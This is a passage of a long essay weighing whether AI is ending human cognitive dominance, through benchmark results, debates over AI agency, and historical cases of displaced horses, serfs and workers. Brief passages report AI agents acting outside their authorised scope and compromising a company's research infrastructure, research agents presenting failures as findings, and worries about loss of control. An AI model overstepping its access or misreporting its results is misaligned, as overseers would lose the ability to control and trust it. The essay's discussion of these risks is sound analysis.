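If dominance means directing what happens on Earth, we should see its beginnings in what happened to other species. *Homo sapiens* reached Australia by about 50,000 years ago and the Americas by at least 15,000 years ago. Archaeologists have no generally accepted evidence that earlier human species reached either place. Anthony Barnosky and colleagues (2004) compared how many genera (groups of closely related species) of large animals each continent lost towards the end of the last ice age.

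| Continent | Large-animal genera lost |
|---|---|
| Africa | 18% |
| Eurasia | 36% |
| North America | 72% |
| South America | 83% |
| Australia | 88% |

Losses were lowest in Africa, where animals had evolved alongside humans, and highest in Australia and the Americas, where they had probably never met humans of any kind before *Homo sapiens* arrived. The climate was also changing, and some researchers think that in North America it did more harm than hunters did. But the same animals had survived earlier warm and cold periods. Islands provide the clearest cases. Mammoths survived on Wrangel Island in the Arctic until about 4,000 years ago, long after they had died out on the mainland. The giant moa birds of New Zealand disappeared within about two centuries of the first settlers' arrival around 1300.

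Measured by weight, human dominance came much later. Lior Greenspoon and colleagues estimated in 2023 that people make up about 36% of the total weight of all mammals, livestock about 58% and wild mammals only 6%. At the end of the ice age, four million people weighing 50 kilograms each would have come to 0.2 million tonnes, about a hundredth of the weight of the wild land mammals that survive today. Yet foragers could wipe out the largest animals without being numerous. Neither measure is a direct test of control, though. Cattle, for example, have no such control even though they now outweigh people.

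The starting date therefore depends on who counts as human and on whether the question is about intelligence or dominance. If "human" includes Neanderthals and our other extinct relatives, humans may have been the most intelligent animals for a couple of million years. *Homo sapiens* has probably held that position alone only since about 40,000 years ago. Its dominance over other large animals spread region by region, starting in Australia at around the same time or a little earlier, and became worldwide only as farming and then industry let people take over most of the land.

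That dominance belonged mainly to groups. Human brains were already about as large as ours 300,000 years ago, although their shape kept changing until perhaps 35,000 years ago. Since then, human power over the rest of nature has grown enormously with no increase in brain size. One person with a spear was no match for a mammoth, but a band of hunters could kill one with weapons and methods that none of them had invented.

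## Have AI systems ended human cognitive dominance?

AI systems have not ended human cognitive dominance, though they can now beat most people at many kinds of mental work, and everyone at some. They remain unreliable on long, open-ended projects, and people still decide what the systems work on and whether they run. Writers who accept this still disagree about whether AI is a new kind of agent or another product of human organisation, like the company or the state.

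### Hard mathematics and unfamiliar games

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's benchmark of mathematics problems that few people can solve. Its hardest level, Tier 4, contains research problems that can take a specialist weeks, each with a definite answer that a computer can check. In July 2025 the best model solved about 5% of them, according to the Chinese technology site QbitAI. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, scored 98%.

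These scores come from slightly different tests, because Epoch AI corrected the problems between evaluations. OpenAI helped fund FrontierMath and has had access to many of its problems. Even so, probably no single mathematician could match Astra's score, since the problems come from many specialised fields. But somebody had already chosen and solved each problem, so the score doesn't measure skill at finding questions worth asking.

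The ARC Prize foundation designed ARC-AGI-3 to test how well a system learns something new. A player gets a simple turn-based game without instructions and has to work out what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to win. People have solved every game. When ARC Prize released the benchmark in March 2026, the best AI model scored about 0.5%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%, from two ways of running the same test.

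The set-ups differ in how much the model keeps from its earlier moves. In the Standard set-up, it keeps only the notes it writes for itself. The Provider Adapter set-up also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the record when it gets long, using features that OpenAI built for its own models.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
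| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Memory made more difference than reasoning effort. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no extra reasoning than with maximum reasoning and no adapter. A widely quoted comparison set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but the older model's score came from the Standard set-up, where Astra scored 62.7%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown how much a similar change helped GPT-5.6 Sol.

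The Standard set-up is better for comparing companies' models, because it treats them all alike. The adapter seems fairer for comparing a model with a person, since people remember what they were thinking a moment ago. With the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, but those players were members of the public whom ARC Prize had not chosen for their skill at puzzles. ARC Prize does not call Astra AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of life lacks.

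### How long a task can AI finish?

METR measures AI ability by the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long they take skilled people. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR estimates it succeeds half the time. This was about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR tested in March 2026.

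Succeeding half the time is not enough for most employers. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives the same model's 80% horizon as 4 hours. If its 50% horizon is exactly 16 hours, a simple curve fits both figures:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + t/h)

where t is the time a person would need and h is the 50% horizon.

| Time a person needs | Model's chance of success |
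|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 99% |
| 1 hour | 94% |
| 4 hours | 80% |
| 16 hours | 50% |
| 64 hours | 20% |

On this curve, a user who needs work to be right 99% of the time can delegate tasks that take about ten minutes. The curve is less certain at its ends than in the middle, but the same model can look superhuman or unimpressive depending on how much failure its user will accept.

The horizons are also rough estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, finds that the horizons' doubling time changes by less than 10% under different assumptions, but any single horizon is much less certain. If METR's human times are systematically wrong by as much as people differ from one another, a horizon could be 2.3 times too high or too low, so an estimate of 16 hours could correspond to a true horizon of 7 or 37. The statistician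 William Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that 2-minute tasks are almost as hard for AI models as 30-minute ones. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

METR warned in May 2026 that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. Its November update added much longer tasks, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues still say that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

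AI agents, systems that carry out a task over many steps by themselves, succeed on much shorter tasks in everyday work than benchmarks predict. Naam used data that OpenAI and Google had published about agents working inside the two companies, and calculated that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Benchmark trends would predict tasks 33 times as long at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google. Some of the gap arises because METR measures task length by timing generally skilled programmers, and an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times faster. Even a full tenfold correction would leave the benchmark predictions three or four times too high.

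Even so, agents are improving quickly at this work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. However, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in OpenAI's earlier figures needed at least one human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

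### Two rejected papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could run a whole research project. They found two teams of scientists with unpublished papers on AI and gave each paper's central question to an agent that used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, computing power for experiments and internet access. The scientists then reviewed the agent's versions of their own papers as they would submissions to a leading conference.

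The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed sensible directions, much like those the scientists had taken, but they tested these ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented the failures as findings. Within ten hours both had dropped their most ambitious aims. They asked AI reviewers for criticism dozens of times and never received an acceptance, but responded by adding caveats rather than changing the research. Both finished with time to spare and more than half of their model budget unspent.

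Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. People's papers are often rejected too, and leading AI conferences turn down about three-quarters of submissions. But scores this low are hard to explain by bias alone, and a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in nearly all the same ways.

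OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol also solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks that mathematicians had worked on since the 1970s. It could apparently do this yet fail to produce a publishable paper. One likely reason is that a model can check a proof line by line, but there is no procedure for judging whether an experiment is worth doing or when to abandon a bad idea.

### Why a benchmark score is not general ability

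Most benchmarks use tasks whose answers a computer can check, because other tasks are slow and expensive to mark. Developers can also train models on checkable tasks by rewarding right answers, a method called reinforcement learning. Benchmarks therefore tend to cover the kinds of work at which AI companies can most easily improve their models.

METR's November update included some tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

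People who do well at one kind of mental work tend to do well at others, so a narrow test is reasonable evidence of a person's broader ability. Employers rely on this when they look at exam grades. AI ability is much more uneven. At OpenAI, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, but only 35% of those that involved starting it. A person who could monitor training that well could probably also start it.

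Blaise Agüera y Arcas, an AI researcher at Google, thinks the search for a threshold is misguided. In Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition*, a chapter of his book *What Is Intelligence?*, he argues that AI became general once language models could attempt any task that somebody could describe, and that everything since has been a change of degree. This is a sensible use of the word "general", but cognitive dominance depends on how well a system does those tasks as well as how many it can attempt.

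### AI against organised people

Human dominance has belonged mainly to groups and their collective brains, so AI would not end it just by beating individuals. In *Reckoning with the future; and a singularity story*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) writes that AI is already more capable than most individuals and is on course to be more capable than "all of us in the aggregate". He relies on a chart that combines more than 40 benchmarks into one rising score. But the chart compares AI models with one another, not with organisations such as hospitals or space agencies, so extending its line cannot show when AI would surpass them.

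Mathematics supplies better evidence for Clark. If OpenAI is right about the cycle double cover conjecture, its model solved a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for about fifty years. The model learned from their published work, but so does every young mathematician. A proof is a special case, though, because a single chain of reasoning can be enough, whereas running a hospital means dealing with patients, suppliers, inspectors and broken lifts at the same time, for years.

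AI companies know best how to use AI, and they have not replaced their research teams with it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is part of the evidence that AI speeds up research, but according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), staff told METR that AI mostly assisted them. OpenAI asked its researchers what share of their team they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40%, so they evidently value the agents highly, but most would not give up more than half of their team for them.

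People also control what AI systems need in order to run. Companies choose what to train models to do, and customers choose most of the tasks. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most advanced chips, using machines from a single Dutch supplier. Data centres need electricity from grids that governments regulate. Agents did act outside their authorised scope in 2026. But when OpenAI discovered in July that some had compromised its research infrastructure, it shut down the service it was using for training, Help Net Security reports.

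Being able to switch off one AI system doesn't mean being able to steer the whole technology. Clark says that a coordinated slowdown of AI would probably be good, but that rivalry between companies and countries prevents it. Such rivalry limits human control, though it did the same in the nuclear arms race, which involved no intelligent machines. Outsiders also have little power to check what AI companies are doing. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that evaluators such as METR get access only at the companies' discretion.

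The same article quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who fears that AI systems improved by other AI systems could easily overpower human civilisation. According to Mother Jones, even people who share this worry mostly expect such dangers in a few years rather than a few months. They think a loss of control is coming, but do not claim that it has already happened.

### A new agent or a new kind of library?

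Harari argues in *Nexus* that AI is the first technology that is itself an agent. A printing press cannot choose which books to print, and an atom bomb cannot choose its target, so a person had to decide how to use them. One of his main examples is Myanmar in 2016 and 2017, where Facebook's algorithms spread hatred of the Rohingya minority. Managers had given the algorithms the goal of keeping people on the site longer. Nobody had programmed them to promote hatred, but they learned that outrage held people's attention and recommended more of it.

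Harari is right that the programs made choices that no person had made. But the managers had set the goal and could have changed it, so the case shows dangerous delegation, not a machine with its own purposes. AI is also not quite the first agent people have made for their use, since they bred sheepdogs to decide for themselves which way to run. AI can make a wider range of decisions than a dog can. Today's agents can write software, plan an experiment or negotiate a price, and pass their results to other programs without a person reading them.

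In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argue that large AI models let people use knowledge that others have gathered, as writing, print, markets and bureaucracies do. They reject the idea that the models are agents. The market price of copper summarises what thousands of buyers and sellers know about it, and a bureaucrat's form reduces a complicated life to a few boxes. A language model does something similar with a vast amount of text and pictures. On this view, it makes little sense to ask whether a model is smarter than a person.

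The comparison explains well where AI's knowledge came from. Even Agüera y Arcas, who disagrees with Farrell and his co-authors about whether AI is intelligent, describes models as compressed collective human intelligence. The comparison explains less well what AI does now. Astra had to work out the rules of each ARC-AGI-3 game during play and recorded them in a shorthand it invented as it went, neither of which a library can do. Farrell and his co-authors could answer that markets also produce results nobody planned, and that bureaucracies act as well as store information, although bureaucracies act through the people who work in them.

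### Intelligence and power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who also worked on the study of the rejected papers, argue that AI may be as important as electricity, and that it will spread at a similar pace and remain under human control. Factories took about forty years to get much benefit from electricity, because owners first had to rebuild them around electric motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to spread through the economy too, with more and more people working to direct and check it.

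They also distinguish intelligence from power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings. In their view, people owe their power mainly to knowledge and tools. A highly intelligent machine would have little power unless people gave it access to money, equipment or weapons. For example, the best chess programs have played better than any human for about two decades without gaining control of anything outside the game.

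Evidence from AI companies supports one part of this account and counts against another. Clark does not think AI is a normal technology, yet he describes his colleagues at Anthropic moving into a "verification layer" above the AI systems, much as Narayanan and Kapoor predicted. But adoption there has been fast. OpenAI says that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at list prices, 62% more than in September. Software companies don't have to rebuild a factory to use a better model, so these figures may be a poor guide to adoption on farms or in hospitals.

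Narayanan and Kapoor are right that intelligence does not automatically bring power. But their argument offers limited reassurance, because AI systems could supply their own knowledge and tools if they became good enough at science and engineering. Whether the systems gained power would then depend on how much access people gave them. Clark reports that people at Anthropic are already looking for ways to interfere less with AI systems, because human checks slow the systems down. A company that keeps every check may lose business to a competitor that drops some.

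### A merger of people and machines

Agüera y Arcas thinks AI is the next in a long series of mergers. The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry listed eight major transitions in evolution, such as the origin of complex cells and of insect colonies. In a typical transition, things that used to reproduce independently join into a larger whole and can then reproduce only as part of it. They divide the work, and new ways of storing and passing on information appear. Agüera y Arcas adds farming, cities and industry to the list.

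Some good evidence supports his account. City dwellers depend so heavily on one another and on machines that a lasting failure of all electronics would kill huge numbers of them, while the Pirahã, who live by hunting and gathering in the Amazon, would hardly notice. People and AI systems already divide work, and a trained model is a new way of storing information. But for now, AI depends on people much more than the reverse. People can still have and raise children without AI, so the two do not yet reproduce only as a whole.

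A merger would also not guarantee humans equal control of the result. Mitochondria, the parts of our cells that release energy from food, descend from bacteria that once lived freely. They have become very numerous, but human mitochondria have kept only 37 genes of their own, and the rest of the cell controls most of what they do. If people and AI are merging, it matters a great deal which of them ends up with so little control.

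### States and companies as earlier superhuman agents

The political theorist David Runciman argues in *The Handover* (2023) that people built artificial agents centuries before computers, in the form of states and companies. Thomas Hobbes called the state an "artificial man" in 1651. States and companies own property, sign contracts and outlive their members, and they can pursue aims that few of those members would choose. A tobacco company may sell cigarettes for decades even though many of its employees would hate to see their own children smoke. If Runciman is right, individual people lost their dominance to superhuman agents long ago, and AI is only the latest of these.

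The usual reply is that states and companies relied on human brains to think. Agüera y Arcas makes the same point when he says that before the 2020s all higher-order thinking took place in people's heads, even though computers stored information and followed fixed instructions. This limited both the ideas organisations could produce and how fast they could produce them. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov won a game against more than 50,000 people, who discussed each move online and then voted on it. A large group can do far more work than one person, but it doesn't always have better ideas than the best individual. A modern chess program would beat both Kasparov and the crowd.

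Because organisations relied on human brains, they also needed people's cooperation. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly decided that the alarm was false and reported a fault instead of an attack. Such cases are easy to exaggerate, because large numbers of officials and soldiers have also carried out terrible orders. Still, rulers and directors have always had to consider whether their staff would understand an instruction, leak it or refuse to follow it.

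Runciman's argument therefore shows that individuals had already lost much of their control over events, but not that anything other than human minds did the thinking. AI could take over that thinking without any machine seizing power. If a company gradually replaced its managers, accountants and guards with AI systems, it would keep its property, legal rights and aims. But it would no longer need its employees' agreement, so they would lose the bargaining power that need gave them.

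## What happened in the past to those whose work was no longer needed?

No earlier machine made people in general unnecessary, so each precedent only partly matches the position AI might put them in. Horses lost nearly all their work in rich countries, but they had no property or votes to fall back on. The human cases suggest that people gain bargaining power when others need their work, though this alone has never been enough to make them free. They also suggest that rights can outlast the conditions in which people won them.

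### Horses and tractors

The economist Wassily Leontief suggested in the early 1980s that human labour might be replaced as the farm horse was. Ian Morris, speaking to 80,000 Hours, used the same comparison, along with the disappearance of the Neanderthals. Crediting his Stanford colleague Matt Lowenstein, he said that domestication some 5,000 years ago was at first a great success for horses, because people bred them in ever larger numbers, but that in the twentieth century their population fell "by 90-some percent".

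For a long time machines increased the demand for horses. Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee note that the number of American horses and mules grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, as railways spread. Trains carried goods between stations, and horses hauled them the rest of the way. A 1944 newspaper item, *Show Less Horses*, reports 21.4 million horses on American farms at the start of 1915, when the decline began. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959) counts almost 26 million horses and mules together in 1920 and under 3.4 million in 1958. A hobby website's *Horse and Mule Population In The USA* gives just over 3 million for 1960.

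The horses were as strong as ever, but according to the economist Brad DeLong, in *What would "peak human" look like?*, "at the margin the horse was not worth its feed and care". A horse has to be fed even on days when it doesn't work, while an idle tractor burns no fuel. Csorba cites a 1943 study in which southern farms that used tractors instead of mules cut their operating costs per acre by up to half on some jobs. By 1956, about two-thirds of the farms that still worked horses or mules did so on fewer than ten days a year. Owners bred few replacements, and between 1948 and 1958 about 40% of the animals that left farms were made into animal food, mostly for dogs and cats.

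Morris's figure is roughly right for American farms but much too high for the world. Statistics Canada gives a world total of 106.8 million horses in 1913, which is broadly consistent with its earlier count of nearly 97 million in 37 countries around 1909. The United Nations' *Honoring a Timeless Partner* gives about 60.8 million for 2023.

| Animals counted | Earlier number | Later number | Change |
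|---|---|---|---|
| Horses and mules on American farms | Almost 26 million (1920) | Just over 3 million (1960) | −88% |
| Horses on American farms | 21.4 million (1915) | 2.4 million (2022) | −89% |
| Horses worldwide | 106.8 million (1913) | 60.8 million (2023) | −43% |

The world's human population more than quadrupled over the same period, so the number of horses per person fell by about 87%. Our World in Data's *Number of horses* (2026) explains that such counts also include animals kept for meat or breeding, so the loss of work was probably greater than the fall in numbers. The American Museum of Natural History's *An Enduring Bond* reports that horse numbers in the United States and Canada have risen since their low point, and that people there now keep horses more for recreation and companionship than for work.

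A machine that can do a job does not displace workers until it is also cheaper, so working animals remain common where machines are expensive compared with incomes. The United Nations reports that 112 million working horses, donkeys and mules help support around 600 million people in poorer countries. In the 1950s, American farmers with a few acres of cotton or tobacco kept their mules for the same reason.

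### Why people are not horses

DeLong criticizes a familiar argument about jobs by pointing out that an economist a century ago could have said the same about horses. According to that argument, when machines lower prices, consumers have money left to spend on other things, and producing those things creates work for whoever the machines displaced. DeLong was replying to Joel Mokyr, Chris Vickers and Nicolas Ziebarth, who expect most people to go on having useful work, though they accept that some may need their wages topped up. DeLong thinks people have escaped the fate of horses so far because every machine, from the potter's wheel to the jet engine, needed a human brain to control it, but AI threatens that protection.

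People have other protections, however. Unlike horses, they can own property, so a person without a job can live on rent, savings or a pension. People can also vote for a government that will support them, and they decide which machines to build. A collapse in demand for human work would not reduce the number of people as it reduced the number of horses. Billions of people would still expect to eat and could organise to demand food.

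These protections are unevenly spread, since many people own almost no capital, and they have failed before. Around 240,000 people wove cotton by hand in Britain in 1830, but only about 43,000 did in 1850. Their pay had fallen from over 20 shillings a week in 1805 to about six in the 1830s, at first because too many people had entered the trade and later because of power looms. Few of them could vote, and Parliament refused their requests for a minimum wage in 1808 and 1835. Many of their children found factory jobs, so the families survived the end of the trade. That option would disappear if machines could do nearly every job.

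### Scarce workers after the Black Death

If people lose power when their work loses value, they should gain power when labour becomes scarce. This happened in England after the Black Death. Wages rose steeply, even though Parliament tried to hold them at their old level with the Statute of Labourers of 1351. Serfs, who owed their lord labour and could not leave without his permission, slipped away to other lords who were short of tenants and offered better terms. By 1500, serfdom had almost vanished from England.

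Workers were also scarce in much of eastern Europe, but there the lords gained more control over them. From the late fifteenth century, new laws in Poland, Bohemia and Russia restricted peasants' right to leave, and a Russian code of 1649 took that right away permanently. In 1970 the economist Evsey Domar explained how scarcity could lead to coercion. Where land is plentiful, peasants would rather farm for themselves, so a landowner who wants workers has to force them to stay.

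Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky later combined the two possibilities in one model. When workers are scarce, each worker's output is more valuable, so employers have more reason to use force, but workers also have better places to run to, so force is less effective. Either effect can be stronger. Alexander Klein and Sheilagh Ogilvie compared 11,349 Bohemian serf villages using data from 1757 and found that lords demanded more forced labour where there was more land per worker, as Domar would have predicted.

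Comparing eastern and western Europe is an imperfect test of whether a scarcity of workers frees them. Adam Izdebski and colleagues found from ancient pollen that farming kept expanding in much of Poland during the plague years, so fewer people may have died there. Eastern serfdom also became stricter more than a century after the plague. But if scarcity alone freed workers, it should have done so whatever caused it. Historians still disagree about what else mattered. Robert Brenner emphasised how well western villagers had organised against their lords, while others point to the larger number of western towns where a runaway could find work.

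A shortage of workers helped to end serfdom in England, and serfdom did not return even after the population had recovered and wages had fallen back by 1630. This is encouraging for people who may face competition from AI, but only up to a point, because English landowners still needed people to plough their fields.

### Soldiers, taxpayers and voters

Governments have needed people as soldiers as well as workers. The sociologist Stanislav Andreski argued in 1954 that societies become more equal when a larger share of their people has to fight. Britain seems to fit this pattern. About four in ten men could not vote before the First World War, but in 1918 Parliament gave the vote to nearly all men over 21, to younger men who had served in the war, and to most women over 30.

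In other cases, military service and the vote did not go together. Prussia had conscription from 1814 but kept a voting system that heavily favoured the rich until 1918. Black Americans fought in both world wars, and most of those in the South still could not vote in 1960. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without needing them for any war. Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen found that European governments between 1820 and 1938 were more likely to extend the vote after revolutions in neighbouring countries, which suggests that they acted partly out of fear of their own people. Military service probably helped people demand rights, but governments could conscript men for decades without granting them those rights.

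Jonathan Weigel studied a Congolese city where the government sent property tax collectors to randomly chosen neighbourhoods. Residents of those neighbourhoods were about 5 percentage points more likely than residents elsewhere in the city to attend a public meeting or send the government an assessment of its work. Michael Ross compared 113 countries and found that states tended to become more democratic when taxes rose relative to the services people received, but not when taxes merely rose relative to income.

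Neither study shows that governments must tax work in particular. European kings summoned early parliaments largely to raise money from property owners, and most British workers paid no income tax until the Second World War, a generation after male workers won the vote. They did pay taxes on beer and tobacco, which a government could also collect from people living on a state dividend. Taxes and rights are therefore linked, but less closely than the slogan "no taxation without representation" implies.

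### Governments that live on oil

Oil-exporting states show what can happen when a government does not need its people's taxes. Ross found in 2001 that states more dependent on oil exports were less democratic, even after he allowed for income and several other differences. He suggested that their rulers could keep taxes low, buy support and pay for large security forces.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that such comparisons confuse the effect of oil with the effects of all the other differences between, say, Saudi Arabia and Denmark. They followed individual countries over many decades, some since 1800, and found no general tendency for oil to make a country less democratic. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied that the harm began only in the 1970s, when governments took control of oil profits from foreign companies. If they are right, oil matters politically when the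 ruler gets the money, and an average that includes earlier decades hides the effect.

Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one. Oil seems to do more to keep dictators in power than to bring down well-established democracies. This offers some hope that a country could live off AI profits without losing its democracy.

### When institutions stop needing people

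*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and his co-authors, builds on this kind of history to argue that people influence economies, states and cultures in two ways. They do so deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting a company, but they also have influence because these systems need them to function. A government that ruins its people loses tax revenue. Soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd, as many did in Petrograd in 1917, days before the tsar fell. Even a destructive ideology needs living believers to spread it.

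These limits would weaken as firms and ministries automated, even if each AI system did exactly what its owner asked. A government that needed few people to guard its buildings and draft its laws would lose a reason to listen to the rest.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people live comfortably but have less and less say in what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to get food or land because other uses of both pay more. Early prosperity would not rule out absolute disempowerment. In a simplified model in the paper, wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks, much as horse numbers rose during the age of railways, but collapse before AI takes over the last.

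The paper also explains why one institution may not be able to rescue another. If the state taxed AI companies and gave everyone an income, citizens who once had some power over the government as taxpayers would come to depend on it. The paper suggests watching for this by measuring, for example, how much output comes from AI and how many large business decisions AI systems make.

Being needed did not always protect people. Slaveholders in the American South depended completely on enslaved workers and denied them every right, and eastern lords treated serfs harshly because they needed them. Dependence can also give rulers a self-interested reason for apparent kindness. Kulveit and colleagues cite the political scientist Agustina Paglayan to support the idea that states built schools because they relied on their citizens, but she argues that rulers often built them after violent unrest, to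 teach children to obey. Kulveit and colleagues accept that institutions have done terrible things while depending on people. Their argument requires only that dependence set some limit, such as a slaveholder's need to keep his workers alive.

*Why do we need social singularity?* points out that gradual scenarios like this one assume AI will keep advancing without interruption. That may be wrong, because mass unemployment, unrest or a collapse in consumer spending could slow the investment that AI depends on and give people time to respond while institutions still need them.

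### Existing rights and human owners

One reply to Kulveit and colleagues is that people in democracies already have rights and would not have to win them again. England after 1500 and Norway after 1969 both support this. Retired people are another example, since they do little paid work but vote in large numbers and receive generous pensions in many countries. However, pensioners depend on taxpayers, most of whom expect to grow old themselves. An AI-funded government would have no such reason to identify with the unemployed.

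People can also lose rights in practice that they still hold in law. Louisiana had more than 130,000 registered Black voters in 1896 and about 1,300 in 1904, after the state introduced property and literacy tests. The constitutional amendment that forbade racial discrimination in voting remained law the whole time, but officials, judges and soldiers were no longer willing to enforce it.

Another reply is that people will own the AI systems, so whatever the systems earn will belong to people. This is true under present law, but ownership protects only owners who can enforce it. The sultans of medieval Egypt bought slave soldiers, called mamluks, and trained them as their best troops. In 1250 the mamluks killed the sultan, took power and ruled Egypt until 1517. This precedent shows that a property right gives little protection against the force that is supposed to defend it, though it does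 not show that AI would do the same, because AI systems may lack the mamluks' human ambitions.

### Comparative advantage and the price of land

Critics can also appeal to comparative advantage, though Kulveit thinks it will not protect workers once firms can copy AI cheaply. Suppose a machine can make 100 designs or cook 10 meals in an hour, while a person can make 1 design or cook 2 meals. A person who cooks for an hour saves the machine 12 minutes, in which it can make 20 more designs. The machine's owner could pay the cook up to the value of those 20 designs, even though the cook could have made only one. In a 2024 essay, Noah Smith argued that people could stay well paid for this reason as long as computing power remained limited.

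The cook can't earn more than the cost of the machine time he saves. If an hour of his work saves 12 minutes of machine time, and machine time costs $50 an hour, his hour is worth at most $10. If machines become so plentiful that their time costs $1 an hour, his hour is worth at most 20 cents, or $400 for a year of 2,000 hours.

Even this might be bearable, because the machine would then cook a meal for 10 cents. The danger, as before, is that land becomes too expensive. The cook can afford to eat if the acre that grows his food rents for $200 a year, but not if the owner of a solar farm offers $5,000 for it, even though the cook works as well as ever and still has a comparative advantage in cooking.

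Horses met the same problem. Around 1915, about a quarter of American cropland grew feed for horses and mules, and tractors freed that land for more profitable crops. Comparative advantage determines which work a person or a horse should do, but it does not guarantee that the work will earn enough to support them. Smith recognises this danger and suggests that governments could reserve some energy for human use. Whether governments would do so depends on how much influence people would still have over them once their work was no longer valuable.

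### The closest human precedent

The small oil states of the Persian Gulf come nearest to a society that does not need its citizens' work. About a tenth of the people in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates are citizens. Foreigners do most of the work, and the governments use oil and gas money to pay for much of what citizens need. Citizens live well but have little say in government, which closely resembles relative disempowerment. These countries could not do without the foreigners' work, yet the foreigners have far fewer rights than citizens and can lose their right to stay.

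In this case, people's living standards depend more on whether the state recognises them as members than on whether it needs them. If AI replaced most human work, existing citizenship might protect people in the same way, at least in countries that received a large share of the profits. It would protect people less in other countries.

The comparison is least reliable on force. The Gulf's ruling families still need human officers and guards, have relatives among their citizens, and have seen crowds overthrow other Arab rulers. When protests spread across the region in 2011, Saudi Arabia announced over $100 billion in extra spending on housing, jobs and benefits. A government that could rely on machines to watch and police its people would have less to fear from protests, and so less reason to spend money on its citizens.

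## What do historians conclude, and how far can the past guide them?

Historians who study the very long run disagree about whether AI will end human cognitive dominance, and few say much about scarcity. The past is a fair guide to how slowly new technologies take effect and how often people have announced a new age too early, but a much poorer guide to whether AI will behave like earlier technologies.

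### Eight verdicts

Most historians don't address scarcity directly, and the closest they come is economic growth. In *Future Stories* (2022), David Christian sketches futures that range from collapse to continued growth. Carl Benedikt Frey, an economic historian at Oxford, argues in *How Progress Ends* (2025) that invention needs many people trying different ideas independently, while large organisations are better at spreading known inventions. Countries often stall because they are good at only one of these. On this account, AI could raise growth, or it could help end growth by strengthening the biggest firms.

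Peter Turchin, an ecologist who turned to history, looks for regularities across many past societies. In *End Times* (2023) he argues that states become unstable when wages stagnate and too many educated people compete for a limited number of powerful positions. AI that took over the work of lawyers and other graduates could make this positional scarcity worse.

The historian Jill Lepore is more interested in who makes the forecasts. In *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State (w/ Jill Lepore)*, the journalist Hedges quotes her as saying that technology leaders promise "a world of really endless abundance and no labor". She thinks the public still has time to change course. Mint's *What AI has in common with dogs*, a review of her 2026 book, objects that she overstates the influence of individual billionaires, since the effects of cars did not depend on Henry Ford's political views. But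 those effects did depend on political decisions about roads, fuel taxes and city planning, so the example does not refute her main point.

Joel Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics, says in Marketplace's *Nobel winner Mokyr on innovation, AI and humans messing things up* (2025) that he does not expect AI to replace the human race. Zoltán Boldizsár Simon, a theorist of history, makes no forecast, and in *History Begins in the Future* (2018) he calls it a delusion to think that anyone can know the future.

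The table takes each verdict from the writer's own books, talks or interviews. An empty cell means that the writer gives no clear verdict.

| Writer | Measure used | Scarcity | Cognitive dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris (2023) | Energy capture and social development | The resources people use today could not support an economy thirty times as large | Likely to end, and it is "wildly overoptimistic" to think people control the process |
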